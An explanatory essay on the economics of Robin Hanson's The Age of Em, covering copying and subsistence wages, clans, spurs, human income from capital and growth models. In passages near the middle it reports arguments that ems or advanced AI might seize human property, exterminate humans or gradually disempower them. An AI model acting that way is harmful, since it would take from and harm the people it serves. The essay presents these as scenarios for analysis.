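# The economy of brain emulations in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em: wages, growth and cities

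## Hanson's scenario and what it assumes

*The Age of Em* (2016), by Robin Hanson, forecasts an economy in which software copies of human brains do nearly all the work. Hanson is an economist at George Mason University who earlier studied physics and spent nine years as a research programmer. He calls the copies "ems", short for brain emulations. An em is a computer model of a particular human brain that behaves as that person would. Hanson supposes that ems become cheap to make sometime in the next century or so. He predicts that competition would then push their wages down close to the cost of running them, and that total output would double every few weeks. Most ems would live in a few dense, hot cities. Biological humans would stop working, and those with investments would live comfortably on them.

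Some of these forecasts are based on ordinary economic theory, others on growth models, historical trends or engineering estimates. All assume that ems arrive while human labour is still worth copying.

### How an em would work

In a talk on *The Age of Em*, Hanson explained that three technologies must mature before anyone can make an em. Computers must be cheap, fast and highly parallel. Scanners must record a particular brain in enough detail to show each cell's type and its connections to other cells. Researchers also need a model of how each type of cell takes in signals, changes its internal state and sends signals on. Engineers would then connect the cell models in the pattern recorded by the scan. If the parts are good enough, the em would respond to inputs as the original brain would. With real or virtual eyes, ears and hands, it could hold a conversation and do a job. It would remember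 being the human up to the scan, so it might need to be convinced that it was the copy.

Hanson's scenario does not require anyone to understand how the brain thinks. In *If Uploads Come First*, Hanson (1994) compared the process to "porting" software. A programmer who wants to run an old program on a new machine can study it, guess how it works and rewrite it, or can make the new machine behave like the old one and copy the program over without reading it. Hanson argued that the second approach could work for brains because ordinary physics and biochemistry are local and finite, and brains tolerate small disturbances. A roughly correct model of each small unit should therefore add up to a roughly correct model of the person. He granted that such a model might be hard to find.

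Emulating a brain is different from imitating a person's output, which is easier. *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) uses "emulation" only for a model that produces the right behaviour through the same internal causes as the brain, at some chosen level of detail, and calls a model that matches only the behaviour a "simulation". Its example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. The model may reproduce the writer's style and opinions very well, but if asked about a childhood memory missing from the diary, it would probably invent an answer. An emulation would either have the memory or lack it in the way the person did.

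The most important property of ems for the economics is that they can be copied. Anyone with blank hardware can load an existing em into it and get a second worker with the same memories and skills, and the two workers' experiences diverge only from that moment. An employer who has trained one em as a contract lawyer can copy it to get a thousand contract lawyers without training anyone else.

Ems can also run at different speeds, and the cost of running one is roughly proportional to its speed. A kilo-em runs at 1,000 times human speed and experiences almost three years in a calendar day, while a milli-em runs at one-thousandth of human speed and takes almost three years to experience one day.

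Hanson treats ems as black boxes that are close to impossible to redesign. Their operators can switch them on and off, copy them, erase them and change their speed, but cannot splice one person's musical training onto another person's memories. The book allows only a limited set of mental tweaks. This assumption is important because it keeps ems psychologically human, which lets Hanson apply findings about human workers, families and cities to them.

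The assumption is also contestable. In the comments under Bryan Caplan's 2016 review at Econlib, an economics site, a reader named Tom West argued that anyone able to emulate a whole brain would also know how to suppress its self-awareness while keeping its intellect. Hanson replied that nobody knows of a "self-awareness" part that could be removed while leaving the rest working. West agreed, but pointed out that nobody is close to emulating a whole brain either. He could not imagine researchers getting that far without learning vastly more about how each component works, particularly with an endless supply of copies to experiment on. Hanson's assumption holds only if researchers remain this ignorant until ems are already at work, and their ignorance now is weak evidence that they will.

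### Subsistence, Malthusian economies and doubling times

An em's subsistence wage is just enough to cover hardware rent, energy, cooling and space. Suppose the hardware rents for $1.00 an hour, energy and cooling cost $0.90 and space costs $0.10. The subsistence wage is then $2.00 an hour, and an em that earns $1.90 cannot cover its costs.

An economy is Malthusian when its population grows until wages fall to near subsistence. The term comes from Thomas Malthus, who wrote about human populations around 1800. For example, if farmers in a valley adopt a better plough, everyone eats well for a while. But more of their children survive, and after some generations the larger population has brought food per person back to where it began. Hanson suggested in his 1994 article that copying could also push em wages down to near subsistence, without the wait for children to grow up.

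Doubling time is how long total output takes to double. It equals 0.69 (the natural logarithm of 2) divided by the continuous growth rate. At 4.6% a year, output doubles in 15 years (0.69 / 0.046), which is about the pace Hanson reports for the world economy in recent times. An economy that doubled every month would be 4,096 times as large after a year.

### One scenario in great detail

Hanson has worked on this idea for more than thirty years. His 1994 article in the futurist magazine *Extropy* used the older word "upload" and already contained the premise, the copying and the falling wages. He then analyzed machine intelligence in a formal economic growth model, usually cited as 2001. The book followed in 2016, and a 2018 paperback added 18% more text, including sections on slavery and on what might come after the ems. Hanson was still presenting the scenario in a 2026 talk that the Foresight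 Institute recorded.

Hanson assumes that ems are cheap, then applies what specialists already agree on in one field after another, from physics to sociology. He takes the most likely option when one clearly stands out, and the one that is easiest to analyse when several look about equally likely. He sets aside whether ems are conscious and whether a copy is the same person. His main tool is supply and demand, which he applies assuming many buyers and sellers, strong competition and little regulation. He describes the result as the world one would expect if people did the least to avoid it, and says explicitly that nobody has to like it. He also skips the transition, because he thinks people who have settled into a new era are easier to predict than people in the middle of an upheaval.

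Professional futurists usually write several scenarios rather than one, as Anders Sandberg observes in his *Review of Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*. They do this to cover a range of outcomes, partly because each added detail makes a single story more convincing but less likely to be true. Hanson's scenario has hundreds of details, and even a scenario with ten independent details, each 80% likely, has about an 11% chance of being right on all ten.

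In a passage that Sandberg quotes, Hanson himself puts the chance of his exact scenario at much less than one in a thousand. He claims only that the analysis will inform many similar futures. If his key assumptions hold, he expects at least 30% of future situations to be "usefully informed" by it. Whether or not they hold, he expects at least 10%. If the analysis is worthless wherever the assumptions fail, those two figures imply a chance of about one in three that the assumptions hold.

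Hanson's unconditional estimate has since changed considerably. In *Age of Em Paperback* (2018), a post on his blog Overcoming Bias, he gave at least a 5% chance that ems are the first human-level machine intelligence and that his analysis is mostly right about what happens next. In a later post on the blog about why the age of em will happen, he raised his estimate to 80% and offered to bet at even odds, but on a looser claim that doesn't require ems to come first. It says that at some stage after ems become as cheap as the median human worker, em work will earn more than some share of world income, which he left as an X, and that the book will be a useful guide to that period.

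### The assumption that ems come first

The book assumes that when ems arrive, other AI will be less than halfway to human-level ability. If other AI were further along, there might be little demand for em labour. Hanson bases this assumption on an informal survey. Over several years he asked AI researchers, mostly ones he met socially, how far their own subfield had come in the past twenty years as a fraction of the distance to human ability. *Hanson AI Expert Survey* (2014), a page maintained by the forecasting research group AI Impacts, lists answers from fourteen named researchers and a few conference attendees. Most fall between 5% and 10%. Melanie Mitchell said 5% for analogical reasoning and Murray Shanahan 10% for knowledge representation. Claire Cardie gave 20% for natural language processing, while Boi Faltings said that constraint satisfaction (finding values that meet a set of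 conditions) had passed human level two decades earlier. At 5% to 10% every twenty years, covering the whole distance would take two to four centuries.

This was weak evidence even in 2016. According to Bayesian Investor's *AGI Timelines* (2016), the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander complained that Hanson had passed over surveys with validated methods in favour of an informal one that suited him better. AI Impacts, in *Surveys on fractional progress towards HLAI*, extrapolated Hanson's answers to a median of 372 years from 2020 until human-level AI. The same extrapolation from a larger 2016 survey of AI experts gave 36 years. Experience explains part of the gap, since answers from respondents with at least twenty years in their subfield implied 142 years. Answers from those who judged machine learning as a whole, instead of a narrow subfield, implied 32 years.

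In *When will computers be smarter than humans?*, written after the large language model GPT-3 appeared, Hanson still thought human-level AI was far off. He put his median date for it at about 2150 and was "pretty sure" it would not come within thirty years. He argued that there had been striking demonstrations every decade since 1950 and that the share of world income paid for AI was still tiny. He thought emulation was a bit more likely than language models to reach human level first.

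As of December 2026 that looks wrong. Software AI, which is not based on brain scans, now does much of the programming, mathematics and technical analysis that only trained people could do when the book came out. Robert Wiblin, in a 2026 review for the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, finds the evidence of acceleration impressive but less decisive than it seems, because models still do poorly at messy, real-world work. The experiments he discusses include a real café and a shop where AI managers have to deal with staff, suppliers and government paperwork. Still, "less than halfway" no longer fairly describes the field, and extrapolating the survey in a straight line has failed worst in language, where one of the more optimistic answers was 20%.

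Brain emulation has also advanced, but from a much earlier stage. In September 2026 Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* announced a complete map of the brain and nerve cord of a male fruit fly, the largest brain map so far, with about 166,000 neurons. A human brain has roughly half a million times as many. Zanichelli and colleagues report that the largest densely reconstructed piece of mouse brain is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. The largest human piece is about the same size, and people had fully checked 104 of its some 16,000 neurons. No one has yet recorded the activity of more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain at once at single-cell resolution. The cost of mapping has fallen from about $16,500 per neuron for the first worm map to about $100 in recent work on larval zebrafish. At that rate, mapping the 86 billion neurons of one human brain would still cost $8.6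 trillion. The University of Warwick's *How close are we to building a digital copy*, which describes a 2026 review in *Nature Reviews Electrical Engineering*, calls a full synaptic map of a human brain far beyond technical and economic feasibility at present.

The closest thing to a working em is a simulated fly. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) describes how the company Eon Systems connected a model of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body in March 2026. The fly walks, turns and grooms its antennae, but it cannot form memories because the model has no rules for changing the connections between neurons. An em with the same limitation could not do most jobs, which require workers to remember what happened earlier in the day.

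None of this refutes Hanson's guess that emulation is possible within a century or so. It does make his order of arrival very unlikely.

### If software comes first

In the post that gave the 80% figure, Hanson argues that ems would find work even in a world full of capable software. Old technologies often survive beside new ones when the range of uses is wide, as walking and building with wood have, and the range of mental work is very wide. The one advantage computers now have over brains in every kind of work is that their hardware keeps improving, and ems would share that advantage by running on the same hardware. Even if ems earned only 10% of world income, he writes, the scenario would remain fairly relevant. He thinks it "pretty crazy" to expect one team to find a few insights that yield a machine better at nearly everything. But there is reason to doubt his conclusion even without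 such a team. Language models are one family of methods, and they have spread through many kinds of mental work in a few years. To get work decades from now, an em would have to do a given task more cheaply than the software of that time.

Sandberg offers a stronger defence, which holds even if ems find no work. He calls copyable human or machine capital "economic plutonium" and argues that the economy should grow radically once owners can turn capital almost directly into labour, whether through ems or other AI. Hanson likewise argues that AI in general could greatly speed up growth by letting factories make workers, which they cannot do today. On this view, the forecasts about wages and growth depend on cheap copying, and it matters little whether the thing copied began as a brain. The forecasts about em marriages, religion, retirement and loyalty between copies depend on human psychology,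 and software AI gives no reason to expect them.

Caplan, an economist and colleague of Hanson's, doubts that Hanson's psychological forecasts would hold even if ems existed. Hanson reasons that ems will behave like humans because they are copies of humans, but he also expects employers to copy only a tiny, hand-picked group. Caplan asks why employers would not pick the most "robot-like" people, humble workaholics with hardly any personal life. An em economy would then look much like one that ran on other AI. In a later Econlib post, Caplan concluded that at least 90% of Hanson's details would be wrong. Part of his reasoning, as Hanson summarises it in *Caplan Debate Status*, is that most people would not regard ems as human, so no law would protect them at the start, when humans decide which brains to copy and what conditions the copies wake up in.

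In *Caplan on Age of Em*, his reply on Overcoming Bias, Hanson agrees that ems may be more submissive and harder-working than people today, but considers this a difference of degree. He points out that men in the United States, France and Germany worked an average of 68 to 75 hours a week between about 1820 and 1850, yet historians still understand them by analogy with modern people. Workers in rich countries also put up with more ranking and open dominance at work than most foragers would have accepted. He adds that the best model for ems is the few hundred most productive people alive, and that nobody motivates those people with threats.

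The disagreement is about how extreme the selection would be, and neither economist has data on that. The answer matters much less for wages than for the rest of the book, because a docile em needs the same hardware, energy and cooling as an ambitious one. Its employer would have even less reason to pay it more than the cost of those inputs.

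## Economic theory: why copying lowers wages and what humans live on

Hanson's wage forecast could hold even if the economy grew slowly and had no em cities, as long as copying was cheap and a few capable people agreed to be copied.

### The contract lawyer

In 1994, Hanson worked through the argument using a hypothetical em, a contract lawyer who doesn't care either way whether there are more people like her. Someone offers to pay for a copy. The original would keep her spouse, job and possessions, and the copy would start without them. She agrees if she thinks the copy would find its life worth living.

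The copy can start in debt, with a lender paying for its hardware and the copy repaying the loan out of its wages. In the earlier example, hardware, energy, cooling and space cost an em $2.00 an hour, and the hardware part can be treated as the loan repayment. If the lawyer thinks life is worth living with a dollar an hour left over, she will agree to another copy whenever contract lawyers earn more than $3.00 an hour. If they earn $40.00 at first, lenders and copies both gain, so the copying continues until the wage falls to $3.00.

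Suppose a second lawyer, just as good, would be content with 20 cents left over. Her copies multiply until the wage falls to $2.20, and the first lawyer's copies can no longer find work they would accept. Wages across the trade settle near the lowest that any one capable em lawyer will take. There are more contract lawyers than ever, and a large fraction of them are copies of the second lawyer. Hanson's argument holds even if most ems refuse to copy themselves, as long as the willing ones are too numerous to conspire to keep their wages high.

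Moving to another trade wouldn't help for long. If plumbers earn more than some em's minimum plus the cost of learning plumbing, a lender can finance one em to learn it and then copy her.

Hanson concedes that few people today who would make productive ems would work for bare subsistence, but he expects selection to change that. As wages fall, only the ems who still think life is worth living keep copying themselves, so most of the population soon descends from a few people with extreme values. Investors would speed this up by looking for such people, because they are the most likely to repay their loans. He doesn't expect ems to become as poor as possible, though. A line of copies that spends money on skills or rest will outgrow one that doesn't if the spending raises its long-term earnings, so competition removes only the "frills" that don't pay for themselves.

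### Clans and the margin above subsistence

In the book, Hanson expects almost all wages to fall to within roughly a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities once ems from 1,000 scanned humans compete for jobs and 1,000 useful mental tweaks are available. In the example, that is at most about $8.00 an hour. A comment under his post *Age of Em Criticism*, evidently his own, explains both figures of 1,000. Most markets today have a limited number of suppliers, so the number of people and tweaks needed depends on how many kinds of worker the economy's jobs require. He estimates that a thousand people times a thousand ways to train and tweak them should be plenty. This is a guess about the variety of jobs that nobody can check yet.

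A factor of four is a wide range, and the investor Peter McCluskey asked in his *Book review* whether Hanson meant wages 50% above subsistence or 1% above. He thought the book hinted at the higher figure. In an unsigned comment under the review, the commenter guesses that 10% is typical, with variation between individuals. Hanson must have written the comment, since the writer begins by admitting "I should have been clearer". At 10%, the typical em in the example earns $2.20 an hour, which is 20 cents above subsistence.

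Most wages would go to the 1,000 most productive clans. Copies within a clan would not bid against one another, because the clan pays for their training and marketing and has to recover the money. Clans would compete with each other instead, and the best clan at a task could charge a premium equal to its productivity advantage over the next best. In *Boost For Being Best*, a draft of new text for the paperback, Hanson estimates that advantage from the distribution of wages today. The best of 10 billion people at a task would be four or five times as productive as the median person, but only a little over 3% more productive than the runner-up. The premium also depends on enforcing the clan's agreement, because a copy about to lose its hardware would gain by breaking it and working for less.

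### Spurs and slavery

Employers could lower the cost of labour further by using spurs. An em that works 12 hours in every 24 needs two hours of running time for each hour of work, and one that works eight hours needs three. A spur copied from a rested em in the morning and ended at night works for nearly all the time it runs, which is consistent with Hanson's estimate that spurs save a factor of two or three. In his *Book Review*, Scott Alexander gives the example of a surgeon who sleeps well once. The hospital saves that rested state, runs a copy until it tires, and then starts another from the same state. However, a spur's experience is lost when it ends. Hanson still expects spurs to do most em work, often in tasks of about an hour, but jobs that depend on getting to know customers or suppliers would need ems that last.

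Low wages also reduce the profit from slavery. In the example, an owner pays $2.00 an hour to run a slave, while an employer pays $2.20 for a free em. The owner saves 20 cents an hour, which has to cover guarding the slave. Hanson also told Caplan on Overcoming Bias that pain seems useful only for the most routine and physical work. After reading about the economics of slavery, he wrote in a later post there that he still found no support for Caplan's claim that all ems would be slaves.

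Enslaving ems who would work for $2.20 anyway saves little, which is a reason not to do it. But that doesn't protect ems if the law treats them as property from the start, as Caplan expects, and it doesn't deter thieves. Hanson warned in 1994 that pirates who stole one copy of a skilled em might make millions more and torture them into working. Such thieves would avoid the cost of training, the part of an em's price that clans work hardest to recover.

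### Could anything hold wages up?

The education reformer Neerav Kingsland suggested that copying oneself might become taboo, like teenage pregnancy. Hanson answered in *Age of Em Criticism* that taboos against having children did not usually keep labour scarce before the industrial era. The example of the contract lawyer is a stronger answer, because it shows that a taboo on copying fails if even a few capable people ignore it.

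Law is a more serious obstacle. Hanson accepts that strong global coordination could stop the fall in wages, but thinks the necessary surveillance would be hard to manage. In 1994 he also expected some country to defect, and others to copy ems in secret. Secret copying seems the lesser worry. A hidden em lowers wages only if it sells labour, and lowering wages across an economy would take enormous amounts of hardware and electricity, which inspectors could find. Defection is harder to prevent, because a country that allowed copying could quickly become richer than the rest.

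The economist Peter St Onge raised another objection, that running an em would cost so little compared with supporting a human that he doubted the value of human-like labour could fall that far, however many workers there were. Hanson again pointed to history, when labour was usually worth very little at the margin. But the forecast requires only that wages and the cost of an em meet, which could happen above the low cost imagined today. As long as an em earns more than it costs, someone profits by building hardware for another. Either the extra workers push wages down, or the extra demand pushes up the price of hardware, energy and space. The gap closes in both cases, but in the second the owners of those inputs collect the difference.

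### Would competition remove all leisure?

Alexander thinks Hanson doesn't take his argument far enough. If competition selects workers who need little leisure, it should go on to select workers who need none. Employers could give ems the equivalent of stimulant drugs, confined to the parts of the brain where they help, and reload a backup if something went wrong. They could suppress sexual desire. They could even control an em's reward centre directly, which Alexander considers more abject than slavery. He sees almost no interesting difference between a world of such ems and an economy of algorithms that trade with one another and benefit nobody.

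In *Alexander on Age of Em*, Hanson replied that Alexander underrates how useful ordinary human habits are. He argued that breaks make even well-motivated workers more productive, and that wandering minds notice hidden problems and opportunities. Workers who focus only on their tasks often lose out to colleagues who build relationships, he said, and love and sex help people do that. He also pointed out that Alexander held a demanding job as a psychiatrist, wrote long essays in his spare time, and was the sort of person an em economy would copy.

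According to *The Age of Em*, mental fatigue lowers performance by about 0.1% a minute and rest restores about 1% a minute, so roughly a tenth of the workday, or six minutes an hour, should go to breaks. The best clans could also spend their small wage premium on leisure, which Hanson puts at a further two to six minutes an hour in a ten-hour day.

Hanson's reply holds for rest that raises output enough to cover its cost, at least while brains stay as they are. It does little to defend leisure that people value for its own sake, which would be limited to those last few minutes. The research on breaks also describes people with unaltered brains, and a tweak that reduced fatigue would weaken the case for breaks. An employer who can replace a tired spur with a fresh copy already has less reason to pay for rest. Office politics is a doubtful defence too, because it can help one worker get ahead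 without making the firm more productive. Hanson limits his claim to the early em era and says he offers no long-term assurances. His argument is stronger than Alexander's for that period, but Alexander was asking where the process ends.

### Whether ems count as labour

In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) reached a result for artificial general intelligence (AGI) much like Hanson's wage forecast. Restrepo defines AGI as the ability to do all economically valuable work with computing. In his model, either people or computers can do each task, and computers need a fixed amount of computing power per unit of each task. As computing power grows without limit, computers take on every task that growth depends on, such as producing energy or running logistics. People may keep some inessential work, such as hospitality or live performance.

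In the simplest case, where every task is essential, total output approaches A × (Q + H). Q is the economy's computing power, H is the computing power needed to replace all human work, and A is the output from one unit of computing power. A worker's wage is A times the computing power needed to replace that worker. This is Hanson's rule that labour earns what its substitute costs to run. People who keep inessential work earn even less, since otherwise it would be profitable to automate their work.

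Labour's share of income can be no higher than H / (Q + H), where H is the combined computing power of human brains and Q is that of computers. This limit goes to zero as Q grows. With 8 billion people and a high estimate of 10^18 operations a second for each brain, H is about 8 × 10^27. If Q were 10^30 operations a second, human labour would receive at most 0.8% of income.

Hanson, by contrast, expects wages to make up a growing share of world income. The two economists differ mostly because they count different things as labour. Suppose an economy produces $100, of which humans earn $1 in wages, ems earn $70 and owners of other capital receive $29. Hanson would say labour gets 71%, while Restrepo would treat the ems as computing and say labour gets 1%. Under either description, the money ends up with much the same recipients, because the ems spend nearly all of their $70 on hardware, energy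 and space.

But counting ems as labour does not explain why labour's share of income should grow. When two inputs are poor substitutes, making one of them plentiful usually lowers its share. For the wage share to rise, ems would have to replace other capital fairly easily. Hanson expects some of this substitution, and wrote in 1994 that cheaper ems would use fewer computers and other aids. We can't test whether they would replace enough capital, because no em economy exists. His forecast of low wages is much better supported than his forecast of a rising wage share.

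### Human wages

Restrepo also finds that total human wages would be higher than before AGI, even as their share of income vanishes. Any group of workers could withdraw to a zone without AGI and produce what they did before, so a competitive economy has to pay workers as a group at least that much. He notes that the proof fails if production needs other scarce resources. The workers in the zone would need land and energy, and the AGI economy would bid for both.

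Those resources are central to *AGI could drive wages below subsistence level* (Barnett 2025), an essay for the research group Epoch AI. It uses a standard production function in which output equals A × L^a × K^b × W^c, where L is labour (including AGI), K is capital, W is land and A is the level of technology. The exponents add up to 1, and the supply of land is fixed. Suppose the exponents are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. If labour and capital both grow a thousandfold, output grows only about 500-fold, so output per worker halves, and so do wages. If labour and capital both grow a millionfold, wages fall to a quarter of their original level.

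Better technology can outweigh this, as it has since the Industrial Revolution. Barnett thinks it may do so for many years after AGI, but doubts that it can forever. Productivity growth of 1% a year for 30,000 years would multiply output by about 10^129, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. Once progress slows, wages fall towards the cost of keeping a worker going. In a human economy, starvation sets a floor on wages because it reduces the number of workers, which pushes wages back up. With AGI, the floor is the machine's running cost, which may be lower than the price of a human's food.

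Comparative advantage, the principle that two parties gain by each specialising in what they give up least to produce, guarantees that humans gain something from trade, but that gain may be less than they need to live on. Barnett puts the chance of human wages falling below subsistence at one in three within 20 years and two in three within 100. These figures are guesses, but the argument supports Hanson's view that humans could not live on wages alone.

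### Living on capital

Hanson expects humans to live on what they own. Take a woman with a $40,000 salary and $100,000 in a diversified fund. She loses her salary when ems arrive, and the economy then doubles ten times, which at Hanson's rate takes less than a year. If her fund grows as fast as the economy, it is worth about $102 million. If her share of the world's wealth instead falls by 90%, she still has about $10 million, and a return of 1% a year would pay more than twice her old salary. A neighbour who had the same salary but no savings now has no income.

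Hanson's 1994 article argues that people need to own a bit of everything, including shares in the firms that lend to ems, so that they gain as lenders what they lose as workers. For this to work, ems have to repay the loans. Lenders could encourage repayment by refusing credit to every copy of an em who had deliberately defaulted, or by lending to the whole clan at once, but the law would have to allow these practices. People would also need ways to diversify, such as selling a fraction of their future wages for shares in a mutual fund. If voters failed to prepare and demanded help later, Hanson thought politicians should tax ems and compensate the losers rather than ban copies. He admitted that, if each copy counts as a person, such a tax would take from the poor and give to the relatively rich.

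Most people own fewer shares and other productive assets than Hanson's plan requires. Trammell and Patel's *Capital in the 22nd Century* (2025) reports that about 25% of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. The poorer half of Americans hold about half of their wealth in real estate, usually their own homes. Cheap houses contribute little to an automated economy, so their value would probably lag far behind that of shares.

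Trammell and Patel expect full automation to make incomes extremely unequal. They measure this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone has the same income and 1 when one person has it all. It is 0.42 in the United States before redistribution, and the highest on record for any country is 0.63, in South Africa in 2014. They suggest it would be about 0.95 after full automation, even if everyone saved at the same rate and earned the same returns. In practice the rich save more and have access to better investments, so the gap would keep widening. They propose a global, highly progressive tax on capital.

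Hanson's remedy is insurance. In *robots took most jobs insurance*, he proposes splitting a diversified fund into two assets. One pays out only if machines suddenly take most jobs, for example if labour force participation falls from above 35% to below 10% in under ten years. The other pays out only if that doesn't happen by a set date. Workers buy the first asset, and investors buy the second at a discount. Together the two assets always equal the original fund, so whoever splits and sells it takes no risk.

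Hanson estimates that insuring a $30,000 job against a 1% yearly risk would cost about $300 a year. That is a fair price for replacing one year's wages. A worker who needed to replace twenty years of wages would have to buy much more, unless the fund rose steeply after the event. Hanson says he has never persuaded anyone to set up the scheme, and that regulations may prevent its sale to workers. It would help only people with a little money to spare.

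### Whether humans would keep what they own

All of this assumes that ems respect human property. Hanson thinks they might, because societies contain many groups that could rob the others and seldom do. He gives the example of short people, who don't kill tall people because another group, such as blond people, might be next and because some of their best friends are tall. Revolts are more common where groups live apart, as slaves and segregated classes have. He therefore advised letting ems live among humans and use the same banks, courts and markets, and warned against treating them as property or singling them out for heavy taxes. The book adds that retired ems would also be slow and vulnerable, so they would want the law to protect people who live on savings. In the book, however, humans live far from the em cities, which weakens the argument from friendship.

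Caplan, in his review at Econlib, thought Hanson understated how well humans would do. They would be "fabulously wealthy and ultimately in charge", and ems would dominate them no more than ordinary employees dominate shareholders. But he argued that Hanson's own assumptions implied a much worse outcome. Fast ems would experience thousands of years in one calendar year. If each em generation had only a 0.5% chance of seizing human property, about a hundred generations would bring the risk to 40% a year. Hanson replied that he had offered "a reasonable hope", not a guarantee. After a debate with Caplan, he said in a comment at Econlib (2016) that he had meant to put the chance of ems exterminating mankind within a year at no more than 30%.

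Caplan gets his 40% by treating each generation's decision as independent. This is questionable, because institutions that have survived fifty generations may be more stable than new ones. He is himself optimistic because he expects docile ems, who would own nothing while humans kept 100% of the wealth. In *Caplan Audits Age of Em*, Hanson expects the human share of income to fall slowly.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) gives reasons to doubt that even docile workers would leave humans in charge. It argues that economies and states have served human interests only because they needed human participation. Companies that replace people with AI would use their growing wealth to influence policy and public opinion, and a state funded by taxes on AI profits would depend much less on its citizens. The argument also applies to ems and undermines Caplan's comparison with shareholders.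 Shareholders control firms because courts and police enforce their rights, and in an em economy ems would do most of that work.

*Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, a 2026 survey of policies for sharing the wealth from advanced AI, notes that humans and machines may compete for energy, land and minerals. Sufficiently capable AI may also ignore human property rights and take all physical capital. The AI would then decide human incomes, which could be zero. The survey assesses its policies only for futures in which this doesn't happen.

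## Growth models, history and factory data: how fast the economy doubles

Cheap copying pushes wages down, but it also removes what Hanson considers the main limit on growth today, the supply of skilled workers. A workshop with ten lathes and ten machinists can buy ten more lathes within weeks, but the new lathes add little until ten more machinists arrive. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. A machinist takes about twenty years to raise and train.

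In *Brain emulation economies* (2015), Hanson argues that an em economy could keep growing without new inventions, because factories could make workers as well as machines. One factory could make the computers that run em machinists as fast as another makes lathes, and doubling both would double output. In earlier eras, foragers ran short of food sources and farmers ran short of good land. Ems would eventually run out of raw materials and space on Earth, but Hanson thinks their economy could grow enormously first.

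Other economists accept this mechanism. In *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, a survey of growth models, Trammell and Korinek (2023) find that fully automating production would by itself raise growth dramatically, because machines could then make more machines. Automating research would speed this up but might not raise growth dramatically on its own.

### Why faster minds add little

Hanson lists among the myths about growth the idea that an economy run by kilo-ems would grow a thousand times faster than one run by humans. Running costs rise in proportion to speed, so the hardware for one kilo-em could instead run a thousand ems at human speed. The employer gets about the same amount of labour either way, and faster thinking by the operator doesn't make a lathe cut metal faster.

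In *Researcher returns diminish*, Hanson expects each addition of researchers to achieve less than the one before. He therefore rejects an argument that simply multiplies researchers' numbers, quality and speed. According to that argument, the world has had about a thousand AI researchers of average quality at a time, and ems could supply a million, each a hundred times as good and running a million times as fast. Progress would then be a hundred billion times faster, and three centuries of work would take a tenth of a second. Hanson thinks faster research would still help, but his growth forecast doesn't depend on it, because most em growth would come from making more workers and machines.

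### The 2001 model

Hanson put numbers on this in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*. Its production function resembles Barnett's, but with computers in place of land:

Y = A × L^α × K^β × M^γ

Y is output, M is computers and K is all other capital, including education. A and L again stand for technology and labour. The exponents show how strongly output responds to each input. If α is 0.25, 1% more labour raises output by about 0.25%.

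Let g be the growth rate of output. In steady growth, investors earn a constant return, which requires K to grow at the same rate as output, g. Computers get cheaper at a rate d, so their number grows faster, at g + d. Labour grows with the human population, at n, and technology improves at a. Adding these up gives

g = a + αn + βg + γ(g + d)

and solving for g gives

g = (a + αn + γd) / (1 − β − γ)

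Hanson sets α = 0.25, β = 0.5, γ = 0.02, a = 1% and n = 1.5%. He also assumes computer prices halve every two years, which makes d about 34.7%. The numerator is then 2.07% and the denominator is 0.48, so output grows 4.3% a year and doubles in 16 years, much like the real world economy.

If machines can do any human job, computers can supply labour, so labour also grows at g + d. In the formula, α drops to 0 and its value is added to γ, which becomes 0.27. The numerator rises to 10.4% and the denominator falls to 0.23, so growth increases to 45% a year and output doubles in 18 months.

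If some jobs remain open only to humans, perhaps because customers like being served by a real person, growth is slower. With α at 0.05 instead of 0, the doubling time is 27 months. Raising all three exponents by a fifth, and lowering a to keep growth before the change the same, cuts the doubling time to less than six months. Hanson calls the model conservative, and all these versions give doubling times much longer than the few weeks in his book.

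Most of the increase comes from falling computer prices. If prices stopped falling once machines had taken over, d would be 0 and the formula would give 1% / 0.23, or 4.3% a year, the same rate as before. Jones and Tonetti similarly find, in their study of past automation, that when firms switch from workers to machines at the point where the two cost the same, the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes later, because machines keep improving faster than people do.

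The model therefore supports Hanson's claim that growth would speed up better than it supports his estimate of how fast the economy would grow. It also assumes that investors can build any machine instantly and that machines never wear out, so it can't show how long factories would take to produce them.

Hanson also tried a version with learning by doing, in which technology improves as firms gain production experience. Faster growth then brings faster improvement, which raises growth again. He chose the learning rates to reproduce the familiar 16-year doubling. Lowering α from 0.25 to 0.241, and moving the difference to machines, cuts the doubling time to 13 months. Without learning, the same change cuts it only to 14 years. At 0.24, growth has no steady rate and keeps accelerating.

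This version of the model can produce a doubling time of weeks, but also almost any other figure. Changing one exponent by 0.001 turns a 13-month doubling time into endless acceleration, so the model isn't much use for deciding whether the economy would double in weeks or years.

### What past growth modes suggest

Hanson's second line of evidence is the history of growth. In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), he fitted curves to 54 estimates of world output over the past two million years. He found that three growth modes, with sudden or gradual shifts between them, described the estimates well. He added the growth of animal brains as an earlier mode, since human economies could not begin until large brains had evolved.

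| Growth mode | Doubling time | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Animal brain size | 34 million years | – |
| Foraging | 224,000 years | about 150 times |
| Farming | 909 years | about 250 times |
| Industry | 6.3 years | about 140 times |

If the next mode speeds up by a similar factor, its doubling time is 1.3 to 2.3 weeks (6.3 years divided by 140 to 250). If we start from the 15 years the world economy has actually taken to double, the result is three to five weeks. The paper also has a simpler model, a sum of four exponential curves, which splits the industrial revolution into two smaller jumps. Its projections for the next doubling time range from under three weeks to four years.

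The change to a faster growth mode could come with little warning. In Hanson's example, a new mode with a 2.3-week doubling time first becomes noticeable in 2041, when it raises the growth rate by 6%, say from 4% to 4.24% a year. By 2047 the economy has grown by a larger factor than it did from two million BC to 2040.

This projection rests on very few cases. The table has three speed-ups, but the first compares an economy's growth with the growth of animal brains, so only two are transitions between human economies. The data are also poor. Nobody measured world output before modern times, so the early figures combine population estimates with an assumption about how little each person consumed. A commenter on *Does economic history point toward a singularity*, who has also modelled long-run growth, doubts that sophisticated mathematics tells us more than verbal debate when the data are this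 bad.

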